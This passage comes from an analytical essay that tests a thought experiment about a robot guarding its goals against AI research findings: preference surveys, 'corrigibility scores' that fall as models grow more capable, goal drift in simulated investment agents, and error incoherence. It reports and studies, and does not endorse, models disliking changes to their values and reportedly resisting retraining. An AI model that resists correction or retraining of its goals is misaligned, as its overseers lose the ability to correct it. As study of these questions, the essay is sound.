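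In a footnote, Bostrom adds a reason that applies only to agents that treat their own decisions as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will decide. Such an agent might adopt the goal of helping those other agents, because doing so would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. He points out that the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had the goal. This is the weakest of his exceptions because the agent never needs to change its goals.

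People sometimes change their goals knowingly too. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, despite not particularly liking children at the time. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the new goal with it.

Bostrom's remaining exception is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. A robot like this could have the threshold that the commenter ruled out. Its makers might program it to be peaceful until it was strong enough to take the village alone, and then to adopt the T-800's goal. The commenter could answer that its highest goal had included the change from the beginning. The Gandhi-bot is not such a robot, because its makers wrote no instruction to change goals, only a goal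 with the wrong sign.

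## Do the goals of current AI models change as the models become more capable?

The Gandhi-bot is a single robot that goes through repeated upgrades, but today's language models rarely develop that way. A more capable model usually comes from a new training run rather than from upgrades to an old one. If large models turn out to have more peaceful goals than small ones, it doesn't follow that any small model's goals have changed.

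Sociologists have the same problem when they study age. If the sixty-year-olds in a town go to church more than the twenty-year-olds, people may become more religious as they get older, or the older generation may always have been more religious. To find out which, a researcher has to follow the same people for forty years.

Researchers could measure a language model's preferences, train it further on something unrelated to values, such as geometry, and measure them again. This would show whether the preferences survive a gain in capability, but not whether the model chose to keep them. To test that, researchers could offer the model two upgrades that improve its geometry equally, one of which would also reverse a preference, and see which it picks. Repeating the offer after each upgrade would test whether the model keeps its goals by choice and whether it gets better at protecting them as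 it becomes more capable. Easier experiments compare different models or follow one model whose capability stays the same, so they don't test the commenter's scenario, in which a single model becomes more capable.

### Kayaks, parrots and asteroids

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 language models of very different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presented two of these, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which state of the world it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models favour one letter.

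There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, too many to ask about, so a program chose the most informative ones. The researchers then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each event an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², for how much its utility fluctuates:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

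Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. In an invented example, a kayak has an average utility of 1.0, a horse has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.32. The fraction is then 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

If a model chooses a kayak over a horse, the horse over a parrot, and the parrot over the kayak, no utility function fits its choices. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences like these a quarter of the time. The rate of circular preferences fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility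 more than 60% of the time.

This bears on whether the models have stable goals at all, which the thought experiment assumes. Mazeika and colleagues tested their utility functions on answers they had not used for the fitting. That is a harder test than fitting a function to a week of the Gandhi-bot's life after the week is over, which anyone can do. The utilities are still only descriptive goals, but the researchers could also estimate them from a model's internal activations, more accurately in larger models. This is some evidence that the ranking also exists inside the network.

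Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also had more similar utilities. These models tended to give lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, though a few did not. Someone who believes in moral convergence might see this as a sign that intelligence leads machines towards the same peaceful values.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, that the models learned from much the same text. Two students who have read the same textbooks will tend to agree, and the more diligent they are, the more closely they will agree, whether or not the books are right. Separating the two explanations would require training equally capable models on texts with very different morals. If those models also converged, the case for moral convergence would be much stronger.

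### Gandhi's pill as a survey question

The same study included something close to Gandhi's pill. If a model preferred a 10% fall in global poverty to a kayak, for example, the researchers could add a new event to the list: in the future, the model will prefer the kayak. They called this a reversal, and measured its severity by how far apart the two events currently were:

severity = |utility of the first event − utility of the second event|

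The model then compared reversals with other events, using its present preferences to judge its possible future ones. For each model, the researchers calculated a "corrigibility score", the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model gave it. A low score means the model dislikes severe changes to its preferences more than slight ones. The scores fell as the models became more capable.

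This is the study's most relevant result for the claim that capable agents guard their goals better. It fits the earlier calculation, in which the Gandhi-bot's reason to refuse the T-800's goal grew as the Gandhi-bot became more powerful. But the scores could also fall because larger models understand reversals better, even if they are no more attached to their values. A small model that can't follow a complicated question about its own future preferences will answer more or less at random, which gives a correlation near zero, while a larger model that understands the question can answer consistently.

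A model can also express dislike of a change on a questionnaire much more easily than it can prevent one, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show present models actively resisting. They changed the values of one model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 10,196 questions to vote as a simulated citizens' assembly did. In the assembly, language models played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. The training raised the Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Like a Gandhi-bot whose makers alter it without its knowledge, the Llama had no opportunity to decline.

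In other experiments, researchers have reported that models resisted retraining that would have changed their values. This behaviour is better evidence of goal preservation than survey answers are.

### When the model may say "no preference"

Forcing a model to choose in a survey can create the preference that the survey reports. In one of the most widely discussed results from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, a ranking of countries appeared, much as before. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that as the middle option.

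Other models behave like GPT-4o in this respect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models what they preferred and gave them the extra options "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

A forced choice need not invent a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever event it stands for, so averaging over both orders gives 50–50, which their method treats as indifference. However, Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders, and the forced version still produced a ranking. Perhaps GPT-4o has a slight leaning that it acts on only when it must. Similarly, a diner who doesn't mind whether she has soup or salad may still say "soup" every time the waiter insists, but she wouldn't go to any trouble to keep that preference.

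The wording of a question can also affect the preferences a model expresses. According to a GreaterWrong discussion, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, experiments by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggest that models treated some questions as being about which piece of news would be more welcome. The exchange rates make sense only if the model treats the question as a choice about who lives. When the options stated explicitly that saving one group meant letting the other die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

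Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to be about news, and that other phrasings hardly changed the results. The study's checks partly support him. GPT-4o's ranking of events stayed much the same in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different labels for the options. But a ranking that covers everything from kayaks to asteroids can be very stable overall even if the order of closely ranked events changes. For example, most people would prefer a holiday to a toothache in any language, but would give different answers on different days about whether they prefer a holiday in Spain or Italy.

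He also conceded that the models do not have a single utility function. When they could reason before answering, the exchange rates between lives came much closer to one for one. In this small example, the same model gave different values when it had more opportunity to think, though nobody had altered it and it hadn't decided to change its goals. It may have worked out what it valued, as Junior did when it grew into PrimeIntellect, or it may have recognised a question on which people expect equal treatment.

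Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first measured how seven models ranked various outcomes. The models then wrote essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translated Chinese into English. Each task was attached to an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was attached found no reliable difference in quality. The models could vary their effort, since other cues in the instructions did change the quality of their work.

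This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the fitted utilities as goals. They may describe preferences that have little effect on what the model does, whereas the Gandhi-bot's utility function determines everything it does. If a model's ranking doesn't lead it to write a better essay, we have little reason to expect the model to defend that ranking against its makers.

### A fund manager under pressure

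Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, followed individual agents over time. They put four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They instructed each model at the start to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then bought and sold shares in a simulated market, one quarter at a time.

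For 30 quarters, it received messages designed to draw it away from this goal, though none directly ordered it to change the goal. If its job was to reduce emissions, it might read news about rivals making more money, or emails from unhappy stakeholders who thought the fund should concentrate on profits. Other messages contained distracting technical questions. Once it had begun to stray, it also saw articles praising the new strategy.

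The researchers calculated what share of its budget the model put into shares that suited its original goal, and compared this with a run without pressure:

goal drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If a model invested 80% of its budget in suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. The drift score included only movement away from the goal and was averaged over 20 runs.

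When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged across models from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional tools, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

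The stakeholders' emails are a mild version of the makers pointing at the village. Under the plainer instructions, the models often gave in to the emails, but this doesn't refute the commenter's claim that other people's goals give an agent no reason to abandon its own. A fund manager is normally supposed to care what the fund's stakeholders want, so a model might reasonably take their emails as information about its job. Its real goal may have been to manage the fund as its employers wished, which is the kind of goal Loosemore's defender expected engineers to build. The models drifted less under the firmer instructions, which left much less room for that reading.

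The comparison between models gives only mixed support to the claim that more capable models are better at keeping their goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable pair, responded more strongly than the smaller models to the firmer instructions. They were better at keeping a goal when told that nothing else mattered, but this doesn't show that they would be better at keeping it without that instruction. The models also drifted in ways that capability alone didn't explain.

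In another version, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal first. An agent might have to build up the fund's profits until it held $5 billion, then return to cutting emissions. All four drifted more after spending longer making money, though to very different degrees. Some of the drift was a failure to sell the polluting shares the agent had bought earlier. Arike and colleagues regard this as an early form of a failure called intrinsification, in which something an agent wanted only as a means becomes an end. A Gandhi-bot that guarded a bridge for years to keep people alive might likewise go on guarding it after everyone had moved away.

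The agents may not have acquired new goals, though. The researchers found evidence that models become more inclined to repeat patterns as the text in their context grows. After an agent has bought oil shares for many quarters, most of that text records those purchases, and the model may just continue the pattern. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* studied the same conflict between instructions and examples. If repetition is the cause, the drift is more like habit than a change in what the agent wants. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study that drew on the same code, also argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

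These experiments show that a goal stated once in words can lose its influence on an agent's behaviour without anyone deciding to drop it. They don't show what happens as an agent becomes more capable, because the networks' parameters didn't change while they traded, and a new conversation would start again with the original instructions. They also provide little evidence about whether an agent would choose to keep its goals, because no agent examined a proposed change to its goals and accepted it.

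Mazeika and colleagues found that values were much more stable when they inserted their survey questions into long records of programming work. They measured GPT-4o mini's utilities for seven events at ten points in the record, and the values hardly changed. But a discussion of tick labels in a plotting program contains no reason to think differently about saving a child, whereas the traders drifted in a setting full of arguments for doing so.

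### Does a more capable model fail more consistently?

The Gandhi-bot fails its makers in exactly the same way every time. Some researchers expect real machines to fail less tidily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of language models into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. For errors measured as squared distances,

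error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Three archers show how this works. The bullseye is the target, and distances are in centimetres.

| Where the arrows land | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 to the left | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Half 3 to the left, half 3 to the right | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Half on the bullseye, half 4 to the left | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

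An archer who always hits the same wrong spot might be aiming at it, but one whose arrows scatter on both sides of the target evidently isn't aiming at any wrong spot. By this measure, a Gandhi-bot that always spares the village has an error-incoherence of 0 relative to its makers' target, because it misses that target in the same way every time.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even when they split a model's attempts at a single question into longer and shorter halves, variance made up more of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. When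 they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently on nearly every attempt.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, variance also made up a growing share of the errors as networks trained to imitate a simple optimisation procedure got larger. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

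This bears on whether capable models have stable goals at all, and is some evidence against the picture of a single-minded machine. But incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable in every way. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, while a larger one has 5 and 20. The error falls from 100 to 25, but the incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because the larger model has reduced its consistent mistakes more than its inconsistent ones.

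Long reasoning may also be a sign that a model is struggling with a question. People spend longest on the crossword clues they can't solve, and their guesses at those clues vary most. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately allowed models more reasoning, incoherence fell, as it did when they combined several attempts. So the results don't imply that giving the Gandhi-bot more time to think would make its goals less stable.

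A model can answer a science question wrongly without having a wrong goal. A robot that wanted to save everyone in the village might still choose badly among several escape routes, and differently each time. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a definite target because bias is undefined without one, but such tasks mostly test whether a model can do what it is trying to do.

These findings need not contradict *Utility Engineering*, in which larger models were more coherent, because the two studies measured different things. In *Utility Engineering*, models made easy choices, such as between a kayak and an asteroid, by answering with one letter. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. A model may rank simple outcomes consistently and still behave erratically over a long, difficult job. That combination could be worse for the people in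 the village than either a reliable pacifist or a robot with no plans.

### Values that come with the facts

Francis Heylighen, who argued that language models learn values together with facts, thinks they could not be intelligent otherwise. His argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts from the number of options an agent could consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60 ways, or about 4 × 10^88. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could score all these options with a utility function and pick the best.

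This is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of how a machine can ignore what doesn't matter without first examining everything. According to Heylighen, values do the filtering. A thirsty animal, for example, notices water and overlooks most of the landscape. Language models avoid the problem because the values they learned from human writers narrow the plausible next steps. A machine that tried to judge everything by one separate utility function would lose this guidance and have too much to examine.

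Language models have what Heylighen calls acquired preferences, which they learn from people and which the situation brings out. They lack the inherent values of living things, which must keep themselves alive. On this view, a model has no goal of its own to protect, so its answers may imply different values in different conversations.

Much of the evidence fits Heylighen's account. The preferences shift with the wording, they often fail to affect the quality of the work, and the investment goals faded under pressure. The growing similarity between large models is also what one would expect if they learn their values from the same books. The account therefore describes many current models reasonably well, which makes them poor stand-ins for a robot with one fixed utility function.

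His stronger claim, that intelligence and values can't be separated, doesn't follow. An intelligent agent needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but it doesn't need good values to do that. A burglar walking down a street notices open windows and absent cars and ignores the architecture. A T-800 would need to notice where people hide. Models with emergent misalignment still answer fluently.

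Omohundro argues that an agent will keep its goals, even without a survival instinct, if it cares about future outcomes and sees that changing its goals would make them worse. Heylighen would reply that language models have no fixed goal to which this argument could apply. That may be true of a chatbot answering one question at a time, but it results from how people built the chatbot, and they could build a different kind of machine.

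Heylighen considers this possibility and thinks that forcing a model to maximise one thing would make it less flexible and so less intelligent. Chess programs are a counterexample, since they aim only to win and beat every human player, using shortcuts that serve that goal instead of examining 10^88 games. He points out that such shortcuts tend to work for one kind of problem and not for others, and that the world outside chess has no fixed list of moves. The disagreement is therefore about whether a machine could learn shortcuts for the whole world, as people do, while everything it learned served the single goal of maximising the number of dead.
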